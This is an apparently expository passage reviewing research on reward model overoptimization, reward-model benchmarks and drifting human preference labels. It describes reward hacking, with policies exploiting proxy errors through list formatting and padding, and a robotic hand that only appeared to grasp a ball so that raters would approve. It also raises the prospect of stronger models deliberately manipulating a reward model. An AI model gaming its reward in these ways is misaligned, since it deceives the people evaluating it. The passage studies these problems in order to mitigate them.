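If overoptimization exploits the errors of one proxy, several proxies with different errors should be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used openly available models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies ranging from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same labels, differing only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

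They combined the five scores in three ways. The mean is the simplest. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest of the five. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it penalizes answers on which the proxies disagree. In the following made-up example, the multiple is 0.5:

| Answer | Five proxy scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
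| A | 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One proxy badly overrates answer A, which is enough for A to win on the mean. The other two rules choose B.

Coste and colleagues also made a second set with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped, to imitate the disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three ensembles beat the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

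Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single proxy, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Coste and colleagues also reproduced the curves from 2022, but they needed the noisy labels to do so for best-of-n. With clean labels, they found overoptimization hard to observe within the range they could test, so a simulation that shows no decline may have stopped too early.

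The five proxies that seemed to solve the problem had all learned from one gold model and started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead used human preference labels and trained five base models from scratch at each size, using different random seeds. They made five reward models from each base. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but two from different bases disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

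Ensembles of reward models built from different base models worked better than ensembles that shared one base model. On a summarization task, a larger evaluation model rated the summary chosen by the mixed-base ensemble above the starting policy's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the shared-base ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one of these ensembles, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. All five members rewarded these patterns, so neither averaging their scores nor combining them more cautiously could remove the patterns.

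*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same weakness in a model trained on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. Several language models evaluated its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training the share of correct answers fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

### Four rounds of retraining

Another remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they derived what their law implies. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh proxy each time and the same coefficients throughout. Each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the $k$ rounds together give

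$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. For a fixed total distance, a second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third adds $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$. Retraining does not reduce the losses that $\alpha$ already reflects, such as those from selecting for lucky noise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment. Each round has the following steps:

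1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model, which has 7 billion parameters, labels the pairs.
3. The new labels replace the old ones, join them, or mix with a sample of them.
4. A new proxy trains on the resulting set, always from the same initial model.
5. The new proxy supplies the reward, either alone or combined with the earlier proxies.
6. A policy trains against that reward for 6,000 steps. It starts from the original policy, from the latest one, or from a blend of the two.

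They ran four rounds for each combination of choices, with eight random seeds (four seeds for one combination). The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions that it had not trained on.

After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting policy, and it ended up lower than the starting policy's score. After four rounds, each restarting from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive even at long distances. Keeping all the labels worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every combination still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

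Part of the advantage of keeping all the labels must come from quantity, since there are 4,000 by the fourth round, compared with 1,000 in the first. But the proxies trained on only the newest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first-round proxies, so labeling the policy's recent answers helps even without more labels.

Combining old and new proxies worked little better than using only the newest one, at least with the small proxies. With 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the results from keeping all the labels.

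The policy's starting point mattered more. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest one overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no better than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the original and latest policies produced steady gains, but the worst seeds did not recover.

This is a problem for the formula that Gao and colleagues derived, because it describes a policy that continues from round to round and assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ never change. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to prolonged training, which makes a policy's answers less varied and leaves later rounds less variation to learn from. A new proxy may then produce a smaller gain than the formula predicts. They stress early stopping for developers who do not restart from the original policy.

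Wolf and colleagues conclude that reward models "increasingly approximate ground-truth preferences" over the rounds. Their algorithm uses the same gold model as the ground truth in every round, so the proxies are approaching one fixed function. One would expect them to get closer, since each round adds samples of that function from the region the policy is moving toward.

A fixed gold model also makes old labels look better than they would be in practice. A label from the first round is still correct in the fourth, because the gold model would give the same label again. If human raters had changed their minds in between, keeping all the old labels would have meant keeping outdated ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes repeated retraining "with updated human feedback" as slowing overoptimization with diminishing gains. In these simulations, updated feedback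 only adds labels for new answers.

### Why researchers simulate at all

The most obvious reason to use a gold model instead of human raters is time. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, which required more than a million gold scores. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need almost nine working years. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, all four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor per seed and combination, plus about 18 hours for the gold model's scoring.

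A simulation is also easy to repeat because the gold model always gives the same score to the same answer, so two laboratories with the same files can compare results exactly. Coste and colleagues found the same general pattern as the 2022 experiments without access to OpenAI's models.

The design gives researchers more control than any experiment with human raters because it isolates one cause. If a policy's ratings fall in an experiment with people, the proxy may have been wrong, the raters may have been careless, or their tastes may have differed. In the 2022 design, the labels contain no mistakes by the gold model's standard, so any fall in the gold score must come from the difference between the proxy and the gold model. Researchers can then add other causes one at a time, as Coste and colleagues did with label noise.

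The case for using a fixed gold reward is strong when the goal is to compare two ways of training a proxy or to learn the general shape of the curve. It is weaker when a developer wants to predict how far a real policy can move from its starting point before it starts to disappoint users.

### Where the gold model differs from people

Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and intentions as their main limitation. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the raters approved. A policy can exploit this weakness as well as the proxy's own errors. A simulation without people cannot measure this, so the curves cover only part of the overoptimization a developer should expect.

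"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns that reward models may be too similar to one another. All of the paper's reward models, including the gold one, came from the GPT-3 family. If the proxy and gold models both overrate long answers, longer answers will raise both scores, and the simulation will record an improvement even though people would consider the extra text padding.

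Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of such shared errors. When one reward model chose the answers, reward models with the same base rated its choices more favourably than those with other bases did. An evaluator trained on the same human labels as the proxies also detected less overoptimization than a separate language model did. Shared errors would make the gold score peak later and fall less than human ratings.

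The gold model is also least reliable late in the policy's training, when the experiment depends on it most, because it learned from ordinary answers and now has to score answers unlike any it has seen. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the gold model learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out stories. It then judged stories by policies that had trained against smaller proxies. In one case, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when the gold rating peaked. A reader might like that line once, but the gold model compares only two stories at a time, so its ratings don't account for how often the line recurs. Raychev and colleagues present their results as relative to this gold model, since another choice could change the ranking.

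The last limitation is that the policies were weak. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial behaviour, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the laws might not hold for models that could. Policies in the later experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and Wolf and colleagues used one with 410 million. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so the smooth curves are poor evidence of how they would behave when trained against a reward model they can understand.

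## Checking whether a benchmark score predicts the trained model

Developers usually look up a reward model's benchmark score to estimate how good a policy will become when optimized against that reward model. Several groups have tested whether the score predicts this, all in roughly the same way. They collect a set of reward models, score each one on the benchmark, optimize the same starting policy against each, grade the resulting policies, and correlate the grades with the benchmark scores. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation compares only the two rankings. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the benchmark score does not help predict the policy's grade.

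Each reward model in such a check needs its own optimization run, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a benchmark as a way to predict the trained model's quality with less compute. Grading the trained policies requires a second reference standard, which may be a gold model, a set of tests with known answers, or human votes. A high correlation shows only that the benchmark agrees with that standard.

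### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured reward models against gold models. They trained ten reward models from the same language model and preference data, but first swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the labels, with a different share for each model. Each model then served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. They measured a proxy's accuracy as the share of RewardBench's answer pairs that it ranked in the same order as the gold model, and did not use RewardBench's own labels.

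To grade a proxy, they trained one policy against it and another against the gold model, with the same starting policy and settings. They then computed what they call the normalised drop ratio, where $J$ is a policy's average gold score:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\text{trained on proxy}) - J(\text{start})}{J(\text{trained on gold}) - J(\text{start})}$$

If the starting policy scores 0.2, the gold-trained policy 1.2 and the proxy-trained policy 0.9, the ratio is 0.7. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy-trained policy scores as well as the gold-trained one, and a negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse than it was before.

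The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280. It was 0.61 for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and no KL penalty, but this figure is uncertain because an appendix gives 0.48 for the same reward models, also without a penalty. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the correlation was 0.67, perhaps because the policy then stays closer to answers like those in the benchmark.

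Developers rarely need the whole ranking, though, because they want to pick the best reward model. Wen and colleagues therefore also ranked the policy trained on the most accurate proxy among the policies and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 for a policy that always came second.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal results

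If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. Let $d$ be the gain in gold score for each extra point of proxy score. Wen and colleagues solved the relation between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

If errors were random noise, each point gained on a proxy with 75% accuracy would bring half a point of real improvement. At 83% accuracy it would bring three quarters of a point, and at 90% about nine tenths. The measured values did not all follow this pattern. Some proxies with similar accuracy led to very different degrees of overoptimization, so their errors must have been more harmful than random noise.

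The results also depended on the choice of gold model. With the reward model trained on unflipped labels as gold, the gold score hardly fell during best-of-n sampling, whichever proxy was used to choose the answers. The score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was instead the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Both simulations used the same ten reward models, in different roles. A finding of little overoptimization may therefore be due to the choice of gold model, and anyone who runs such a simulation should repeat it with at least one other gold model.

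Random flips are also a poor imitation of how people's preferences change. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Then 65% of the labels still favour A (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). A reward model fitted to them gives A a smaller lead, 0.62 points instead of 1.39, but still ranks it first. But when people tire of formal letters, their preference reverses on every pair that sets a formal letter against a relaxed one. A reward model trained on the old labels is then consistently wrong about letters, and a policy can exploit that. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 were measured with errors like those of careless raters, so they do not show how well accuracy predicts the outcome when labels are out of date.

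### RewardBench 2 against fixed tests

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against real tasks instead of gold scores. For best-of-n, they used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each question in seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. For each of 113 reward models, they selected the answers it scored highest and averaged their test results. This average had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

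That figure comes from favourable conditions. They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice among them hardly mattered. With the stronger models, even the seven tests no longer correlated with one another. A developer whose policy already answers most questions correctly can't expect the benchmark to predict much about the remaining gains on such tests.

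The reinforcement learning experiment used PPO to train the same language model against 17 reward models and averaged the results of nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones from the same family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
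| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Within the group of nine, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made no visible difference after training. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. PPO results therefore plateaued above a modest level of reward model quality.

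The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers in best-of-n sampling, but they were poor training targets for PPO. The one that scored 72.9 raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained base model and differ only in the later stages of training, so a mismatch in those stages was enough to cause this. Changing the KL penalty did not fix the problem, and Malik and colleagues found the same difference between best-of-n and PPO on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

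A single correlation can mislead when it includes very bad reward models. Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark score and the result after PPO, but without the three deliberately bad ones, the correlation is −0.72. For best-of-n, the correlation among the same 14 reward models is still 0.66. Anyone who reads or runs such a check should look at the plotted points and check whether the correlation holds without the reward models that nobody would use.

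The trained models are scored on fixed tests that, like RewardBench 2, mostly reward correct answers. Agreement between RewardBench 2 and these tests is useful to a developer who wants a policy that solves problems, but it doesn't show that either matches what people currently like.

### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them, because the policy learns from how much better one of its answers scores than another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that a given policy produces to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

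In the following made-up case, the policy gives answers A, B and C equally often and almost never gives D. Both reward models use the full range from −1 to 1.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Reward model X ranks all six pairs correctly. Reward model Y reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. But nearly all of X's reward range is the gap between an answer the policy never gives and the other answers, and X's reward variance is 0.00007, compared with 0.19 for Y.

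Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities. A training step then changes each number in proportion to

$$p_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

where $p_a$ is the answer's probability, $r_a$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. For answer A this comes to 0.003 with X and 0.2 with Y. After one step of size 1, training on X has raised A's share from 33.3% to 33.4%, while training on Y has raised it to 40.3%. Average true quality goes from 0.500 to 0.501 with X and to 0.547 with Y, in spite of Y's mistake.

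Razin and colleagues prove a general version for ordinary language models. The time training needs to raise any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, that minimum time is ten times longer, other things being equal.

They also ran a test that measured results against a gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of answers, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11, while the other five ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training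 with one proxy worked better than training with the gold model, whose variance was 0.26.

After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the perfectly accurate reward model was deliberately built to be bad for training. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. That makes sense, because a reward model that gives very different scores to answers but ranks them wrongly will quickly train the policy toward the wrong ones. Accuracy also matters more later in training, when the gold score levels off sooner with a proxy than with the gold reward and may fall.

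Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so a leaderboard cannot list a single value for each reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, the best reward model differed between language models. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models failed to improve Tulu, though the published scores are not enough to confirm this. A developer can measure the variance without training by sampling a few answers per prompt from the policy, scoring them with each candidate reward model, and putting the scores on a common scale.

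Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. It would select the right answer every time with X. This helps explain why accuracy has predicted best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results.

### The top of the ranking

Even for best-of-n, average accuracy can miss what matters, because the method uses only the highest-scoring answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average quality of the chosen answer as

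$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers whose proxy score is at quantile $u$. With n = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A reward model could rank the other 99% perfectly and still make bad choices.

If $Q$ never falls as the score rises, drawing more answers never lowers $V$. If $Q$ turns down near the top, $V$ may fall once n is large enough to reach that region. At very large n, the behaviour of $V$ depends on the proxy's errors. If true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, best-of-n keeps improving when the errors are normally distributed and plateaus when their tails are somewhat heavier (Laplace). With very heavy tails, its quality falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer, because an extreme score is then more likely to reflect an extreme error than a good answer.

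To find such cases in practice, Gui and colleagues subtract the average quality of all answers from the average quality of the top-scoring answers, and call the difference the tail excess. If 60% of a policy's programs work but only 50% of the top-scoring eighth do, the tail excess is −0.10. They computed it for 13 reward models on the five PPE tasks with checkable answers, where each prompt has 32 answers. It was negative in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in coding. With Nemotron-340B as the reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 7.6 percentage points less often than choosing one at random. With InternLM2-7B, the drop was 17.1 points.

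They then used half of the prompts to decide where to cap n and the other half to test whether the cap helped. Tail excess almost perfectly identified the cases that benefited, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy, measured on the same answers, reached 0.972, a difference too small to be meaningful. So accuracy remains a good warning sign if a developer measures it on the right task with the policy's own answers. Unlike accuracy, tail excess also indicates how large n can safely be.

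RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 was measured with 16 answers, so it is no evidence about a system that draws 1,000. If a reward model goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, the fault can change the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points when the system draws 16 answers, but by up to 63 points when it draws 1,000.

### Which benchmark designs predict best

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a differently built benchmark would predict the trained model better. They compared 16 designs on the same 500 mathematics problems, using 14 public reward models. Because these problems have checkable answers, they could measure whether the chosen answer was correct, as well as use a gold model, so disagreement between raters could not affect the result.

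For each reward model they drew 1,024 answers to every problem and traced two best-of-n curves, $f$ for the true reward and $g$ for the proxy reward. Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

The measure is 0 if the proxy reward tracks the true reward exactly. Computing it takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so a benchmark that predicted it with little compute would be useful. The reported results are $r^2$, the square of the correlation. The correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2 would be an $r^2$ of 0.76.

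| Correct answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| The same, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
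| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics items. Scores from this design predicted almost nothing about the trained model. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by length or style without checking the mathematics. Adding wrong answers improved the prediction only if they came from different models. RewardBench 2 largely follows that principle.

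Wen and colleagues also found that more answers per prompt improve the prediction, but only slightly. Going from two answers to five raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Drawing the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction.

The benchmark design that best predicts overoptimization is not necessarily the best choice. Kim and colleagues found that one design had an $r^2$ of almost 0.9 for $\gamma$, the degree of overoptimization, but only 0.74 for results after PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83 for those results. They recommend using the degree of overoptimization as a diagnostic and not as the goal. These figures are also high partly because the benchmark items and the curves came from the same 500 problems. When Wen and colleagues replaced a growing share of the benchmark's prompts with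 paraphrases, the correlation with PPO results fell steadily.

### Sending the trained models to voters

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues had people judge the trained models' answers, which none of these measures does. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had nine reward models pick preferred and rejected answers. They used each reward model's picks to train a separate copy of the language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without scoring new answers during training. Chatbot Arena users then compared answers from the nine copies and three unmodified models, without knowing which model had written them, and cast 12,190 votes.

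The trained copies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's rating scale, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap means voters would prefer the best copy to the worst about 56% of the time. The original model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement or made the model slightly worse.

Accuracy on PPE's stored votes predicted these ratings better than the other measures did. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training, so a reward model's worst case matters more than its average. A reward model's success at reproducing the overall ranking of 20 language models had almost no relation to its value for training. Among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively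 with the ratings.

With only nine reward models, however, the correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95, and it was the highest of many that Frick and colleagues computed. The published accuracies on hard prompts have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, but this drops to 0.28 without the two Athene reward models, which came first and second. DPO also gives a policy less opportunity than PPO to exploit the reward model, because in DPO the reward model judges only the original model's answers. Frick and colleagues note that other measures may be more useful to developers whose method carries a higher risk of overoptimization.

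A reward model can also do well when judged by votes and badly when judged by correctness. InternLM2-7B hurt results the most in the coding test by Gui and colleagues, yet the copy of the original model trained on its choices ranked third of nine among voters, 26 points above the original. The tasks and methods differ, so both results can be right. A developer of a coding assistant would still have good reason to avoid a reward model that a developer of a general chatbot might choose.

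PPE's stored votes and the votes on the trained models came from the same website, and the second set came from a single week, 10 to 16 September 2024. Voters' preferences at the time, including any bias toward long or well-formatted answers, could raise both the benchmark score and the final rating. If users' preferences have changed since then, accuracy on the stored votes may still predict those ratings as well as before but be worse at predicting what users would choose now. Testing this would require new votes on both the benchmark pairs and the trained models.

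## Checking whether the labels have gone out of date

If people's preferences change after a benchmark is published, each reward model's score stays the same but no longer measures how well the model matches what people want. How misleading the scores become depends on how many labels people would now reverse, and even more on which ones.

### What outdated labels do to a score

Suppose a reward model has accuracy $a$ on a benchmark of answer pairs, and raters would now reverse a share $f$ of the labels. If the reversals are unrelated to the model's errors, it stays right on the correct items whose labels still hold and becomes right on its old errors whose labels have flipped:

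$$a_{\text{now}} = a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

If 10% of the labels are flipped, a reward model with 90% accuracy would score 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, and one with 86% accuracy would score 78.8%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2 because the formula multiplies every gap by $1-2f$, where $f$ is the fraction of labels flipped. The order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

Label reversals that follow a pattern can change how models rank. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs. Models A and B are both right on 810 of them, only A is right on 90, only B is right on 50, and both are wrong on 50, so A scores 90% and B scores 86%. If raters would now reverse 50 of the 90 labels that only A matched, A drops to 85% and B rises to 91%. Each of these reversals gives A one fewer correct answer and B one more, so 21 would be enough to put B ahead.

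Outdated labels can easily favor one reward model over another when the two models, A and B, learned from labels of different ages. If A learned the taste for formal letters that the benchmark records, and B learned from people who had tired of them, A will match most of the outdated labels.

The swing is smaller when each item has four answers, as most do in RewardBench 2. If raters no longer prefer the answer that A scored highest, A still loses the item, but B gains it only if B gave its highest score to the answer they now prefer.

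### Voters who became harder to please

To find out whether people's verdicts change, researchers need people to judge the same thing repeatedly over a long period. Voters on Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and pick one, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The site came close to providing the repeated judgments by accident, because some of its models stayed the same for more than a year.

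Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used only votes on pairs of unchanged models, which were either dated versions that the vendor had promised not to alter or models with published weights. The sample has 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Chen and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time, so the arrival of better models could not affect the result directly.

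The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. But when voters picked an answer in 2024, they chose the stronger model's as often at the end of the period as at the start. The monthly trend in the stronger model's share of these votes was 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, that is consistent with a change of at most about 1.9 points in either direction. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months.

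A simple model of voting explains how both can be true. Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter who accepts anything above 5 picks the first, and a voter who expects at least 7 rejects both. The two voters still agree that the first answer is better.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise:

| Votes included or factors held constant | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
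|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Prompt language, content and difficulty held constant | 1.63 |
| Only easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between major updates to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Only changes between any two updates to the page | 1.03 |
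| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise persists on easy prompts, so it is unlikely to be due only to harder prompts making the same models fail more often. It also appears among models whose answers kept a stable length. This is some evidence that it wasn't caused by vendors changing the hidden instructions or length limits of supposedly fixed models, since such changes would often alter answer length.

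The last three rows concern the voters. Individual voters became harsher over time, so enthusiasts joining early and sceptics joining late could not alone explain the harsher average verdict. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The study identifies voters by network address, so some of those it counts as one voter may be households or offices.

Seeing one strong answer did not make a voter harsher on the next pair. This is consistent with a standard that rises slowly with general experience of AI, though Chen and colleagues could not measure what other AI systems each voter had used. They also could not tell whether voters demanded more or had become better at spotting flaws, but either change would make an old "acceptable" label out of date.

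### The dip in 2023

The evidence that comparisons stayed stable is weaker for 2023. In the first months of the data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that picked one answer) fell 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level.

The trend over the whole period is still nearly flat, at 0.13 points a month, but 92% of the votes come from 2024. The early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so the dip may be partly noise. It may also be a real change, such as voters coming to value something the weaker models did well. The study is therefore less reassuring about comparison labels from spring 2023 than about those from early 2024.

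### Correcting for a rising standard

Chen and colleagues also showed how to distinguish a model getting worse from voters getting stricter. For a given model, they estimated how much the share of "both are bad" verdicts changed each month on pairs that did not include the model. They then subtracted those changes from the verdicts on pairs that did include it and checked whether any trend remained.

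Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 24% in July. If that share rose by 8 points on other unchanged pairs over the same months, the corrected figure for July is 16%, so only 1 point of the 9-point rise is specific to this model.

Before correction, 17 of the 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each showed a significant rise, and the average trend across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After correction, only three showed a significant rise, and the average trend was 0.19 points a month. A company that tracked user approval without such a correction could easily have concluded that an update had damaged the model.

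Correcting for changes in raters' expectations requires including some of the same answers or models in every round of rating. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed set of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models, because fixed models still receive new prompts. They also recommend reporting the uncorrected figure, because people who now expect more really are less satisfied.

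### Ratings age faster than comparisons

When raters score a single answer, they rely on their own standard of what is acceptable or what deserves 7 out of 10, but when they compare two answers, they can judge one against the other. In 2024, voters' absolute verdicts drifted at an annual rate of more than 20 points, while their average comparison did not change. A benchmark of chosen and rejected answers should therefore stay valid longer than a benchmark of grades.

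If the standard behind a benchmark's acceptability labels tightened by as much as the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% on the 14 pairs, at least 7.8% of the labels would be out of date. A reward model that had learned the older standard would keep its high score while approving answers that people now reject. Developers who mix grades from different years have the same problem, because a 7 from 2023 does not mean the same thing as a 7 from 2024.

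A flat average is weaker evidence than a rising one because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the stronger model wins 665 of 1,000 comparisons, and voters then change their minds on 160 of them, 80 in each direction. The stronger model still wins 665, but 16% of the labels are out of date. If those reversals were unrelated to a reward model's errors, a reward model that was 90% accurate on the old labels would be 77.2% accurate on the new ones.

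Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether voters had, for instance, come to prefer short answers for casual questions and long answers for technical ones, because their data contain no prompts or answers. A benchmark's labels are judgments about individual items, and the stable average does not show that those judgments have stayed the same.

### Leaderboard scores and style effects

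Developers who cannot repeat old votes might look for changes in preference in a leaderboard's history. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in 2025 by LMArena, the site's later operator, tracks model scores and the effect of style over time. It draws on votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 and came with a public set of 140,000 conversations.

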